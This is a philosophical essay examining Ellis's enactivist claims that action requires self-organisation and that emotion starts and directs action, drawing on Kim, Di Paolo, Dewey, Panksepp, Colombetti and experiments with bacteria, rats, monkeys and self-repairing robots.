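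A stroke may kill the cells that control a woman's right hand, so that she can't hold a cup. Over the following months she may recover some of her grip as surviving parts of her brain take over control of the hand. Different cells now maintain roughly the same pattern of activity. Ellis sees the same tendency in drug users, whose brain receptors change in size and number to offset the oversupply, and in embryos, where brain cells that a researcher moves to a new region become the kind that belongs there.

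The evidence that the brain reorganizes itself after injury is mixed. In 1996 Randolph Nudo's group reported on squirrel monkeys with damage to part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. In monkeys that then practised picking up food pellets, the rest of the hand area survived, and in some it spread into tissue that had controlled the elbow and shoulder. Monkeys without this training lost still more of the hand area. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that the brain doesn't really reassign tissue to new functions after an injury, and that recovery comes from learning and from abilities the surviving tissue already had. If they are right, the brain still compensates for lost parts, but partly by drawing on spare capacity, which an engineer could also build into a heating system.

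The contrast also depends on which part fails. A person whose brainstem fails stops functioning as completely as the thermostat does, while a heating system with two sensors keeps working when one breaks. Ellis allows for this by saying that self-organising systems replace their components as well as they can. But then the difference between the brain and the thermostat looks like one of degree.

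Scientists often use "self-organisation" more broadly. *Self-Organization in the Nervous System* (2017) quotes the physicist Hermann Haken, who applies the term to any spontaneous formation of structures or functions, including in physics and chemistry. For example, a thin layer of oil heated evenly from below forms regular cells in which the oil rises and sinks. If the heat stops, the cells disappear, and the oil does nothing to find more heat. Ellis needs the narrower sense, in which the system also seeks out and replaces what its pattern requires. Newton also relies on self-organisation, concluding that people's everyday understanding of their surroundings results from a self-organising process.

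### If the physical causes are enough

When a woman reaches for a cup, her hand moves because muscle fibres contract, and they contract because motor neurons fire. One can trace the causes back through the chemistry of her brain without finding a non-physical one. Philosophers call this causal closure, the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, combined closure with a principle of exclusion, that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause at a given time. If the chemistry suffices for the woman's movement, then her decision doesn't cause it, unless the decision simply is the chemistry. The same applies to the organisation of her body as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, according to which behaviour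 has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one. Kim makes an exception for independent causes, as when two bullets reach a man's heart at once. The exception doesn't apply here because, as *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* explains, a pattern isn't independent of the parts that make it up.

Ellis accepts causal closure. He doesn't appeal to quantum physics to avoid it, because conscious processes correlate with brain mechanisms at a scale where ordinary causes operate. He is also impatient with theorists who say that a higher level of organisation "constrains" a lower one. A working bulb constrains what a lamp's switch can do without making the lamp self-organising.

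However, he states the problem in a form that is too strong. If some set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome, he writes, no other condition can be necessary for it. The lamp shows why this is false. With the bulb and the circuit in order, pressing the switch is sufficient for the lamp to light. A current through the bulb is also necessary, and it is a different event from the pressing of the switch. The two don't conflict, because pressing the switch produces the current. In general, if S guarantees E, and E cannot happen without N, then S guarantees N:

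S → E and E → N, so S → N.

Even if one condition is sufficient for an event, another can be necessary for it. The state of a woman's neurons may therefore suffice for her movement while her decision is also necessary, provided that her neurons could not be in that state without her having decided. Nonreductive physicalists generally accept this assumption.

Dropping the rule helps Ellis, because his own solution breaks it. He goes on to say that, in the given circumstances, a process is necessary and sufficient for whatever its parts are necessary and sufficient for, even though the process and its parts are not identical.

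But the correction doesn't answer Kim, whose principle is about causes and not just conditions. Suppose a barometer is so reliable that no storm ever comes unless it has fallen. Its fall is then necessary for a storm, in the sense used above, but doesn't cause the storm, since both result from the drop in air pressure. The woman's decision might be like the barometer's fall. Ellis has to show that the whole pattern causes something, not only that it is always present when the parts cause something.

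### Ellis's reply to Kim

Ellis's reply begins with multiple realisability, the idea that different physical parts can carry the same pattern. For example, any of three sets of neurons, x, y or z, could carry it. He admits that this alone solves nothing, because on any given occasion only one set, say x, is carrying the pattern, and x seems to do all the causing.

In his interview with Maruszewski, Ellis explains what persuaded him to go further. The philosopher Robert Francescotti argued in the late 1990s that when a pattern A is necessary or sufficient for an effect B, it is so whichever parts carry it. The woman would still have picked up the cup if y had carried her decision instead of x, so x wasn't necessary. John Mackie had shown earlier that a cause is necessary and sufficient for its effect only given certain background conditions. It then occurred to Ellis that a self-organising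 system, of the kind Stuart Kauffman describes, could control those conditions itself. If x is damaged, the system can make it possible for y to carry A instead. In *Curious Emotions*, Ellis describes this as an ability to rearrange the conditions that determine whether a small-scale event is sufficient for what follows.

Ellis goes too far in saying that neither x, y nor z is necessary or sufficient for B. None of them is necessary, but if x is sufficient for A and A is sufficient for B, then x is sufficient for B. If x is sufficient only under certain conditions, then x and those conditions are sufficient together. Kim could make the same argument about the brain's repair after a stroke, when neurons grow new connections in response to chemical signals that have causes of their own. Leaving chance aside, the physical state of the brain on Monday, together with everything that reaches it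 from outside, is sufficient for its state on Tuesday, including the rearranged background conditions.

A better defence uses a difference-making account of causation, which identifies the cause of an event by asking what would have had to be different for the event not to happen. The woman would still have reached for the cup if slightly different neurons had carried her decision, but she wouldn't have if she hadn't decided to. So her decision made the difference, rather than the exact set of neurons. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, show that on such an account the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others, depending on the facts. The philosopher of science Lauren Ross similarly argues that in biology, when many different small-scale causes can produce the same type of outcome, the small-scale detail can be objectively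 less explanatory than a higher-level description.

With this help, a modest version of Ellis's answer still holds after the correction. A whole organism can be a cause even though its parts obey ordinary physical laws. But Ellis also wants to explain how a system can start actions that are not merely indirect results of what happens at the micro-level, which he tells Maruszewski is the biggest challenge. The argument does not show that any system can do this.

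The defence also works for thermostats. A thermostat starts the boiler because the room is below eighteen degrees, and it would have done so whichever air molecules had touched the strip. So although Ellis needs an answer to Kim, that answer can't separate action from reaction. The remaining candidate, repair, might identify the kind of system that can act, but it doesn't identify which events in that system are actions. When a doctor taps a man's knee, his leg kicks, and his body may be mending a cracked rib at the same time. He is a self-organising system, but neither the kick nor the mending is something he does. Ellis relies on motivation, with emotion as its source, to identify which events are actions.

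### A bacterium and a candle flame

Original enactivists approach the problem through autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for the way a living cell continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that holds them together. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argued that self-production alone only distinguishes a system that continues from one that stops, and doesn't explain how things could be getting worse for a system while it continues. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to register whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its survival and to change course accordingly.

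A candle flame shows what is missing without adaptivity. It keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax and draws it up the wick, and the rising hot air pulls in fresh oxygen from below. But when the wax is nearly gone, the flame does nothing about it. (Mark Bickhard, whose work on motivation appeared in a volume that Ellis and Newton edited, uses the flame to make much the same point.)

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* changes how it swims when the sugar concentration around it changes. It can't steer, and the surrounding water soon jostles it off course. It swims forward for a second or so, tumbles to face a random new direction, and swims again. As it swims, its chemistry compares the sugar concentration now with that of a few seconds ago. If there is more sugar now, the next tumble tends to come later. The bacterium therefore swims further when heading towards the sugar than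 when heading away, and gradually moves to where there is more of it.

For Di Paolo this is already a simple form of agency, because the bacterium regulates its relation to its surroundings in a way that affects its survival. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) say that an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, have norms by which things go well or badly for it, and itself modulate its exchanges with its surroundings. A leaf drifting downstream doesn't modulate anything. A man's tremor comes from inside him and affects his surroundings, but it doesn't serve any norm of his.

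Di Paolo's account and Ellis's repair criterion can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A fly that takes off from a hot surface is regulating its relation to the limits of what it can survive, though it can't regrow a lost leg. A patient under anaesthetic continues to heal but isn't doing anything. Di Paolo's account fits both cases more naturally, and it applies to particular pieces of behaviour as well as to whole systems.

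Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, also reject the view that cognition consists in satisfying internal demands. They think a creature that obeys its inner drives is no more autonomous than one that obeys a stimulus. Ellis traces action to the organism's needs, but he avoids this mistake because he means the needs of the whole organism, which can change with it. *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* describes a patient who has taken increasing doses of a drug until he depends on an amount that would kill most people. The drug is good for him because of the kind of system he has become, so no fixed inner list of good and bad things could have determined in advance that it would be.

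*E. coli* is a less clear example of action than enactivists sometimes suggest. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to feed on galactose still swim towards it. The swimming changes when a molecule attaches to a receptor, whether or not the molecule nourishes the cell. That looks like a reaction, which natural selection has preserved because it usually leads to food. In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo addressed this problem with a computer model of a simple cell whose metabolism directly controls its swimming. Some real bacteria behave like this, and *E. coli* has a receptor that tracks changes in its energy supply. The same cell may therefore count as acting or reacting depending on which receptor is guiding its swimming.

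None of this requires the bacterium to be conscious. Adaptivity by itself shows only that sugar is good for the bacterium and that the bacterium behaves accordingly. It doesn't establish that anything in the cell is *about* sugar, although enactivists describe the bacterium as making sense of sugar as food, which sounds like a claim about intentionality.

### Which came first?

Active systems also depend on inputs. The bacterium needs both the sugar and the sugar's effect on its receptors, and Nudo's monkeys needed training. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that autonomy is compatible with this dependence. Each process in an autonomous system depends on others in the system, but the whole still needs matter and energy from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of spiders that breathe underwater by trapping an air bubble in their abdominal hairs. The bubble works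 as a gill, so part of the spider's surroundings becomes part of what keeps it alive.

Ellis holds that the response must occur *first*, and that it then acts on the incoming signals to produce a stimulus. This is a stronger claim than that organisms are active while they receive inputs.

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), the American philosopher John Dewey questioned the division of behavior into a stimulus followed by a response. Psychologists of the time described a child reaching for a candle as a series of separate steps. The light is a stimulus and reaching is the response, then the burn is a stimulus and pulling back is the response. Dewey objected that the child was already looking, and that her head and eye movements helped determine what she saw. Her sight then guides her arm as she reaches, and if her eyes wander, so does her hand. After the burn, she sees the candle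 as a light that will hurt if she touches it.

A sudden loud noise seems to be a better case for putting the stimulus first. Dewey replies that the noise is a different experience for someone reading a book, hunting, or keeping watch alone in the dark. Hearing it also involves the position of the head and the tension of the ear muscles. He concludes that the process is a circuit in which "stimulus" and "response" are roles, and that one event can have both.

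Dewey's argument here is mainly about consciousness. He grants that the noise may come first as a physical event, but claims that the noise *as heard* depends on what the listener was already doing. Someone could accept this and still think that the noise simply caused an unconscious state that was about the noise.

Even on consciousness, Dewey supports Ellis only in part. He does call the child's movement primary "in a certain sense", but a circuit has no first step. The bacterium's swimming takes it into stronger sugar, and the sugar prolongs its swimming, so a description of the circuit could start with either. Ellis can reply, correctly, that the bacterium was swimming before it met any sugar and would have kept swimming without it, but a robot vacuum cleaner also starts moving before it bumps into anything.

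Dewey didn't think such circuits were confined to living things. His examples include the circulation of the blood and the self-binding reaper, a machine that cut grain and tied it into bundles. He says that if we describe these processes purely as physics, they contain no stimulus or response, any more than a burning log does. The distinction applies only when we consider the end the sequence serves. This seems right, and it makes what came first less important than whose end the sequence serves, which in the reaper's case is the farmer's.

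### Robots that lose a leg

Engineers have since built machines that pass the test Ellis's thermostat fails. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret described a six-legged robot that could find a new way to walk after losing a leg. They had first used a simulation of the undamaged robot to store about 13,000 gaits, with an estimate of how well each would work. When damage slowed the robot, it tried a promising gait, measured the result, and revised its estimates for similar gaits. It usually found a working gait within two minutes, without being told what was broken.

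Other machines can replace parts as well as manage without them. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described robots made of bar-shaped modules with magnetic connectors. These robots can take in modules from their surroundings or from other robots, and shed broken ones. One robot added a bar, used it like a walking stick, and went downhill about two-thirds faster.

Ellis could say that these robots maintain the wrong kind of pattern. Cully's robot recovers its walking speed because its engineers chose to measure speed, but the robot's existence doesn't depend on recovering it. The robot could stand unused for a year without harm. A bacterium, by contrast, maintains the activity that continually rebuilds it. Di Paolo and colleagues similarly argue that if a designer has fully specified a system and it cannot regenerate its own constitution, it can only follow the laws of its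 design, however adaptive it looks.

This is a good reply to the case of Cully's robot, but it changes the criterion. Compensating for lost parts is no longer enough, because the system's existence must also depend on the activity it repairs. The appeal to design also needs care, because natural selection shaped the bacterium's receptors much as engineers chose the robot's measure of success. A standard can come from outside and still be the system's own, and this seems to depend on whether the system must now meet it to continue existing. A machine could satisfy that condition if it had to find its own energy and rebuild its own parts. Wyder's robots are a small step towards this, although people make the modules.

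### What "only responds to inputs" can mean

"Only responds to inputs" could mean that a system does nothing until something outside it prompts it, like a doorbell or perhaps a language model. Very few systems fit this description. Robot vacuum cleaners and other systems that run on timers don't, though Ellis would presumably call them reactive. The phrase could also mean that everything a system does follows from its original make-up and what has happened to it since. But if physical causes suffice for what people do, then people also only respond to inputs, and on this reading nothing ever acts.

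Premise (3) needs a definition between these two. One that fits most of the cases counts a system as only responding to inputs if it doesn't regulate its interactions with its surroundings in ways that its own continued activity depends on. Under this definition, a system can depend heavily on inputs and still do more than respond to them. The bacterium responds to its surroundings at every moment, but it does more than respond when it follows its energy supply, because swimming helps sustain the metabolism that powers and controls it.

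By this definition, action is a matter of degree. *E. coli* can regulate little more than when it tumbles. A dog can leave a dry riverbed and look for water elsewhere, and a farmer can dig a well before the drought comes. There may also be a difference in kind between things that exist only as long as they keep some activity going and things that simply persist, like the robot in the cupboard. The tardigrade, a tiny invertebrate, blurs this distinction a little because it can dry out, stop nearly all its chemistry for years, and revive when wet. The bigger problem for Ellis is that the distinction puts a candle flame in the same group as the dog.

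If action comes in degrees, then line (5), that a system that only reacts has no intentional states, directly excludes only the systems at the bottom of the scale. For the rest, either intentionality comes in degrees too, or Ellis and Newton have to say how much self-regulation is enough for intentional states. Di Paolo and his co-authors would be comfortable with degrees, since they see living and cognitive systems as a continuum. Ellis warns other enactivists not to talk as if self-organisation automatically explained consciousness, and he adds emotion and imagery as further requirements for it. He is less clear about what a self-organising system needs for its states to be about anything.

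## Emotion as what starts and directs action

Ellis uses motivation to distinguish what an organism does from what merely happens in it. According to premise (4), emotion supplies and directs this motivation. Whether this is true depends heavily on what counts as an emotion, and Ellis uses the word more broadly than most psychologists do.

### What Ellis means by emotion

Suppose a woman has been walking in the hills for hours. Sweating makes her blood saltier, and her body counteracts this by retaining water in the kidneys and making her readier to drink. Ellis would call this tendency a motivation, and the woman has it before she notices anything. In *Curious Emotions*, Ellis defines an emotion as the process that monitors how well such motivated activity is going and forms a sense of what needs doing. In the walker, this process would register that she is becoming dehydrated even though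 her kidneys are retaining water, and give her a sense that she needs to find some. She may feel this as thirst or vague unease, or she may not feel it yet.

The definition is hard to reconcile with premise (4). If an emotion monitors motivated patterns, those patterns must already exist, so the emotion can't supply them. Ellis (2008), in *Non-consummatory Motivations*, calls emotions "barometers of success" for actions that the organism initiates. A barometer only measures, but in his theory the walker's monitoring also changes what she does next. It turns a general tendency to restore her water into a specific motive to leave the ridge and head for the trees. A better version of the premise is that emotion directs motivation and starts particular actions. The living body supplies the basic motives, as the theory of self-organising systems already implied.

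### Balance, boundaries and extropy

Ellis groups the needs behind emotions into three kinds. Homeostatic needs, such as the walker's need for water, concern the body's internal balance. Needs for boundary protection concern keeping the body intact, as when she recoils from a dead sheep in the stream. "Extropic" needs push an animal towards more activity than balance requires, and might send her on up the hill to see what is over the top. Ellis thinks one can roughly classify the primary emotions by which need is at stake and whether something is helping or blocking it. The walker's relief at finding a stream and her frustration at finding it dry would then both concern her need for water.

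Extropy is the unusual part of the scheme. A cat could keep its weight and blood sugar steady by sleeping nearly all day and eating little, or by playing for hours and eating more. These are different "basins of attraction", the dynamical systems term for conditions that a system tends to settle into. Ellis defines extropy as a preference for the higher-energy basin, even when the lower-energy one would keep the animal in balance equally well.

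His example of a conflict between needs is a runner near the end of a race. Fatigue, thirst and breathlessness make the runner want to stop, but his interest in finishing keeps him going. Resting would restore his chemical balance sooner, so it would be hard to explain why he keeps running by homeostatic needs alone.

Ellis argues against the view that all motives derive from consummatory needs, which an animal satisfies by consuming something. Behaviourists such as Clark Hull held that animals learn to value other things by associating them with food, drink and the like. On that view, the runner has learnt that finishing brings praise and that praise tends to come with other good things. Ellis answers with a problem he finds in Freud's later work. If consuming were the only ultimate aim, an animal that had eaten and drunk its fill would have no motive to do anything, and death would be the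 most complete satisfaction because it ends every need.

Animals don't behave as though that were so. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys learnt to take apart a mechanical puzzle, and kept doing it, without any food reward. This is better evidence than the runner's case, because nobody had praised the monkeys for solving puzzles.

It is less clear that extropy explains what the monkeys did. Ellis treats explanations from natural selection as part of the view he rejects, that selection favours whatever best serves consummatory needs. But cats could have evolved a separate motive to play because kittens that played grew up to be better hunters. This wouldn't reduce play to hunger. Ellis describes extropy as something that *some* complex systems *sometimes* seek. That does little more than restate that kittens play, and it doesn't explain why lions, which are no less complex, rest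 for most of the day.

The runner raises a further problem for premise (4), since his strongest bodily feelings are pushing him to stop. Ellis can reply that emotion monitors the whole organism and not just its aches. That seems fair, but it would help to have a way to tell which need is stronger that doesn't depend on whether he finishes.

### From thirst to the stream

*Curious Emotions* presents emotion as the bridge between action and representation. The walker's need for water primes actions such as drinking and going downhill before there is anything to drink. As she scans the hillside, whatever bears on these actions stands out. She notices a line of greener trees and then a faint trickling. She attends to the sound and has some imagery, perhaps hardly noticeable, of kneeling and cupping her hands. She could also wade in the stream, wash her socks or skim stones, but none of this occurs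 to her.

Ellis says that in this sequence, what the walker searches for becomes *conscious* to the extent that it resonates with the imagery her readiness has produced. According to the summary of his book, emotion also determines "in part" the *content* of cognitive processes. In the interview, Ellis and Maruszewski discuss how these claims fit together. The felt motive for an action supplies the feeling in a conscious state, and the pattern of resistance that the action meets supplies what the state represents. In the walker's case, the feeling comes from wanting to get to the water, and she learns the shape of the bank from where it crumbles under her.

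There is good evidence that a need can change how a cue affects an animal. William Allen, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues (2019) recorded from about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of mice that licked for water when they smelt a particular odour. In thirsty mice, the odour set off activity that quickly spread across the brain. Once the mice had drunk enough, it no longer did. Stimulating thirst-sensing neurons in the sated mice returned the brain to its earlier state. The thirst preceded the odour, as Ellis's order requires. However, Allen and colleagues described their result as showing how a motivational state affects how the brain transforms sensory input into behaviour. A computational theorist could accept that description and treat thirst as one more internal variable.

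The order of events is less favourable to Ellis in Paul Cisek's affordance competition model, in which the brain prepares several available actions in parallel and the actions compete. In *The motivational role of affect in an ecological model*, Gabriel (2021) proposes that emotion biases this competition by making some of the actions more salient. When Cisek and John Kalaska showed monkeys two possible targets for a reach, neurons in the premotor cortex began to prepare both movements, then dropped one when a later cue settled the choice. Here the sight of the targets starts the actions, and something else selects among them. If emotion does the selecting, it directs action without starting it.

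Both accounts leave a question about how a state comes to be about something. The trickling sound stands out to the walker because it is the sound of something to drink. Some process in her must already have distinguished it from the wind in the grass, or her thirst could not have made it stand out. Ellis allows for this by saying that *preconscious* evaluations of affordances direct conscious attention. But if those evaluations are already about the stream, then emotion explains why she becomes conscious of the stream, and something else has to explain how any state of hers came to be about it. Ellis answers that the evaluation consists in matching the sound to something she was already anticipating.

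### Panksepp's SEEKING system

Ellis bases the claim that emotion starts action from within mainly on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. Panksepp argued that mammals share a small set of emotional systems deep in the brain, including RAGE, FEAR and SEEKING, and capitalized their names to distinguish them from the everyday words. The SEEKING system uses the chemical messenger dopamine and runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, at the base of the forebrain, and on to the frontal cortex. Gabriel, following Panksepp, describes it as always in operation and as "a goad without a goal". It gets an animal to act and persist, and produces the experience of wanting. People whose SEEKING system is very active report a "can-do" feeling.

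Much of the evidence comes from stimulating this pathway. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a weak current through electrodes deep in the brain. Many psychologists concluded that the current gave pleasure. Panksepp noticed that the animals sniffed and searched excitedly while the current was on, and didn't behave like animals enjoying a meal. He concluded that it made them look for something.

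Elliot Valenstein and colleagues had reported in 1968 that rats that usually ate when stimulated would start to drink or gnaw wood if the researchers took the food away. This suggests that the current produced a general urge and that the surroundings determined how the rats acted on it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later studied rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in this pathway. These rats would starve beside their food, but they licked their lips normally when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer sought it.

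Gabriel also describes patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who received deep brain stimulation through electrodes implanted near the nucleus accumbens. In interviews with Sanneke de Haan and colleagues, they reported being interested in more of the things they could do and speaking up more in company. They also became less anxious, so the stimulation may have acted on whatever had been holding back their seeking rather than on the seeking itself.

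Ellis uses SEEKING against the theory that reward and punishment drive behaviour. In the interview he says Panksepp showed that the emotional brain initiates motivated processes independently of external rewards. The rats without dopamine support part of this, because they show that pleasure isn't enough to make an animal act. But a reward theorist can accept that behaviour begins without a reward. B. F. Skinner held that an animal first *emits* a movement, with no particular stimulus causing it, and that a reward then makes the movement more frequent. His theory could therefore accommodate a system like SEEKING that keeps rats active.

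The same dopamine pathway also plays a large part in learning from reward. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when the monkeys got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkeys had learnt that a light predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and their firing dipped if no juice followed. They seemed to be signalling the difference between the reward the monkey got and the one it expected. Gabriel includes this "reward prediction error" among the functions of SEEKING. SEEKING may explain why the walker looks around at all, but she presumably looks towards greener trees because she has found water near such trees before.

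Ellis could point out that some rewards are not consummatory. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2009 that monkeys preferred to find out early how much water they were about to get, although knowing did not change the amount. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of this information as well as to the prospect of water. This finding is a difficulty for Hull, but a modern reward theorist can add information to the list of rewards. It is then hard to say what she and Ellis still disagree about.

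Other critics doubt that the brain contains the kind of separate emotional systems Panksepp described. Kiverstein and Miller (2015), in *The embodied brain*, argue that what a brain region does depends on the network it is working with at the time. They cite a review by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues of brain-imaging research from 1990 to 2007 on anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. Every region that was active for one of these emotions was also active for at least one other. The amygdala, which many people think of as the brain's fear centre, also responds to merely new things. This evidence bears on SEEKING only indirectly, because SEEKING wasn't one of the five emotions and brain scanners of that period gave a poor view of the small, deep structures Panksepp studied through stimulation.

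Joseph LeDoux raised an objection in 2012 that matters more for Ellis. He argued that circuits like these control behaviour that helps an animal survive, and that one can't infer from the behaviour that the animal feels anything. Panksepp thought the circuits did produce feelings. If LeDoux is right, a rat's SEEKING system could start its actions without contributing to its consciousness. Premise (4) could still be true, because emotions in Ellis's sense may be unfelt, but it wouldn't support his claim that only active systems are conscious.

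Another, simpler difficulty is that a goad without a goal starts action but doesn't direct it. The direction of the walker's action comes from her need for water, what she has learnt and what the hillside offers. Ellis can say that emotion is all of this working together, but Panksepp's system alone doesn't support that conclusion.

### Why only some affordances invite action

Gibson said that an affordance stays the same when the observer's needs change, and several enactivists have tried to add an account of how those needs affect action. Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, distinguishes affordances from solicitations, which are affordances that draw a particular creature to act here and now. A pizza affords eating whether or not someone wants it, but it solicits eating only from someone who does. Similarly, a shoe affords throwing, but few people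 notice this unless they are angry.

Maiese uses the term "affective framing" for a bodily way of picking out what matters to a person before she has thought about it. When someone is frightened of driving in snow, her heart rate, posture and grip on the wheel are part of how she takes the road to be dangerous, and they determine what she attends to. She doesn't first collect facts about the road and then assess them. Maiese argues that without such a filter, a person would face an almost endless range of things to do.

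Social rules influence the filter as well as needs. Maiese points out that passengers in the quiet carriage of a train could talk loudly but are seldom tempted to, because they have absorbed the rules. She counts this as affective framing too, on the grounds that a trained sense of what is appropriate is also felt in the body. But the passengers' restraint could equally be a habit that no longer involves much feeling.

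The distinction between affordances and solicitations limits how far premise (4) supports the larger argument. Premise (1) connects an object's meaning with its *affordances*, while Maiese's account, like Ellis's, explains why some of these become *solicitations*. A woman who isn't thirsty can still understand that a stream is something to drink from, and her belief is still about the stream. Emotion therefore seems to determine what she does with that understanding at the moment. To show that emotion is necessary for having the understanding, Ellis would have to argue that nobody could have learned what streams afford if nothing had ever mattered to them. This is again a claim about how creatures acquire meanings, and none of the evidence about selection tests it.

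In *Bodily Affects as Prenoetic Elements in Enactive Perception*, Bower and Gallagher start from Noë's sensorimotor theory of perception and his example of someone who holds a bottle with her eyes closed and feels a whole bottle, though her fingers touch only parts of it. They object that her practical knowledge of what moving her hand would reveal is knowledge of how to explore the bottle and gives her no reason to do so. Without some motivation to explore, they say, this knowledge is of no use to her.

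This is surely right about exploring, but it's less obvious about perceiving. Someone with no interest in the far side of the bottle still seems to feel that it has one. Bower and Gallagher anticipate something like this objection, and admit that nothing in principle requires a perceiver to always be in an affective state. Drawing on Husserl and Ellis, and on Panksepp through Ellis, they suggest that people are by default mildly curious about whatever comes next, so a person with nothing particular to do doesn't become an "affective zombie". Their general claim about perception therefore depends on SEEKING, or something like it, always being active.

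Two of Bower and Gallagher's examples are weaker than they looked at the time. Dennis Proffitt and colleagues reported that people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper, which Bower and Gallagher take to show that a burden changes how the hill looks. In 2009 Frank Durgin and colleagues told some people that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity, and the effect disappeared. Many of those who weren't told this had apparently guessed what the experimenters wanted. Bower and Gallagher also cite a finding that judges granted about 65 per cent of prisoners' requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one, which they connect with hunger. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break.

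Kiverstein and Miller draw on the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda, who described emotions in *The Emotions* (1986) as changes in action readiness. In an emotion, a person becomes ready to change or maintain her relation to something. In fear she is ready to get away from it, and in anger to move against it. Kiverstein and Miller add that this readiness involves the whole body, and that the affordances that matter to a creature elicit it. They also think that a living thing never quite reaches equilibrium with its surroundings, so it always has something to improve.

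Frijda's idea helps Ellis by tying emotion closely to action. A readiness to flee is already the beginning of fleeing, much as Newton's action imagery is the beginning of a movement. But Frijda thought that an emotion typically arises when a person appraises an event as bearing on her concerns, and Kiverstein and Miller likewise say that affordances elicit readiness. Ellis denies that emotions are responses to events. Yet when a walker who was not looking for adders nearly treads on one, her fright does seem to be a response to it. Ellis could rightly say that she was already disposed to protect her body, but the adder still explains why she was frightened just then.

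### Appraisal by the whole body

Giovanna Colombetti goes further than any of these writers. In *Enaction, sense-making and emotion* (2010), she takes up Di Paolo's account of the bacterium that regulates its own behaviour in a sugar gradient. For such a cell, one concentration of sugar is good, another better and a third not enough. She calls this sense-making cognitive because the cell distinguishes among conditions, and emotional because the distinctions have value for it and move it to act. She concludes that there is "no room for emotionless cognition". She sees fear and anger as special forms of something that all living things do, and doesn't claim that bacteria are ever frightened or angry.

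She also opposes the usual psychological account of appraisal, the process by which a person evaluates a situation. In *The Feeling Body*, Colombetti and Thompson (2008) trace how psychologists came to separate appraisal from the body. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed in 1962 that bodily arousal is much the same in different emotions, and that people tell which emotion they have by interpreting their circumstances. Many later theorists held that all the evaluating happens in the head and that bodily changes, such as a pounding heart, are by-products.

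Colombetti, in *The Enactive Approach To Emotions*, replies that the whole organism does the appraising. When the walker finds the stream bed dry, the sinking of her shoulders is part of how she takes it badly, rather than a reaction to a prior conclusion that it is bad. Colombetti adds that the brain regions researchers associate with evaluation and those they associate with emotion influence each other so thoroughly that nobody can cleanly separate the two.

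Colombetti's description of experience is persuasive, at least for sudden disappointments, but her argument from the brain doesn't establish all that she claims. If evaluation and emotion share the same regions, then the brain has no separate organ of appraisal, but it doesn't follow that shoulders and stomachs appraise anything. People with spinal cord injuries, who get much less feedback from their bodies, still report strong emotions. Colombetti could fairly point out that their faces, hormones and vagus nerves remain connected to their brains.

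Kiverstein and Miller offer a more general argument with the same conclusion. They hold that emotion and cognition are inseparable in the brain, that emotion involves the whole living body, and therefore that cognition does too. Nowakowski (2015), in a commentary on *The Embodied Brain*, objects that this is circular, because they use neuroscience to support an embodied view of cognition, but the embodied neuroscience they set out to defend must already assume embodiment. The inference is also doubtful. Only the lungs take in air, even though the heart and lungs constantly depend on each other, so cognition could likewise be inseparable from emotion without involving the whole body.

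These claims are all about living things that have both cognition and emotion. Even if the two always occur together in mammals, a system might be able to have one without the other. Colombetti rules this out, but she does so by how she defines the terms.

### How much the word "emotion" covers

Premise (4) therefore faces a dilemma. Ellis has already defined action as behaviour that starts from a system's own motivation, so if "emotion" covers every motivation, (4) merely repeats (3). If it means an emotion that the person feels, much of what people do is a counterexample. People can change gear, scratch an ear or lock the front door without feeling anything about it that they could report.

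Bower and Gallagher have a good answer to the second half of the dilemma, which is that a state can affect what people do before they feel it. People often say they didn't realise how hungry they were until they sat down to eat, though the hunger had been making them irritable and drawing their eyes to bakeries for an hour. Ellis's definition allows for such unfelt emotions, and the man at his front door may have an unfelt concern for his belongings.

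One can't extend this answer to every routine without making it empty. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another, and ended up in bed. They had no wish, felt or unfelt, to go to bed. Christopher Adams produced something similar in rats in 1982. He trained them to press a lever for sugar pellets and then made the pellets repulsive to them by pairing them with illness. Rats that had pressed a hundred times now pressed less. Rats that had pressed five hundred times went on much as before, although they no longer wanted what the lever used to deliver. (Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to show the same effect of long practice in people, and reported in 2018 that they had failed each time.)

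The rats were hungry, so some motive may have kept them active, but it didn't direct them to the lever, which was useless to them by then. Ellis might say that their pressing had become a reaction. That is consistent with his definitions, but it means that much skilled human behaviour may also be reaction, including some that people ordinarily count as their own actions.

Colombetti would reject the choice between motivation and felt emotion. She uses "affectivity" to mean the basic condition of caring about one's own existence and activities, and she thinks only creatures with affectivity can have emotions or moods. Someone can therefore be in an affective state without having any emotion or mood. Her position is coherent, and the claim that only living things care about anything isn't trivial. But saying that their caring guides what they do adds very little to saying that they have motives.

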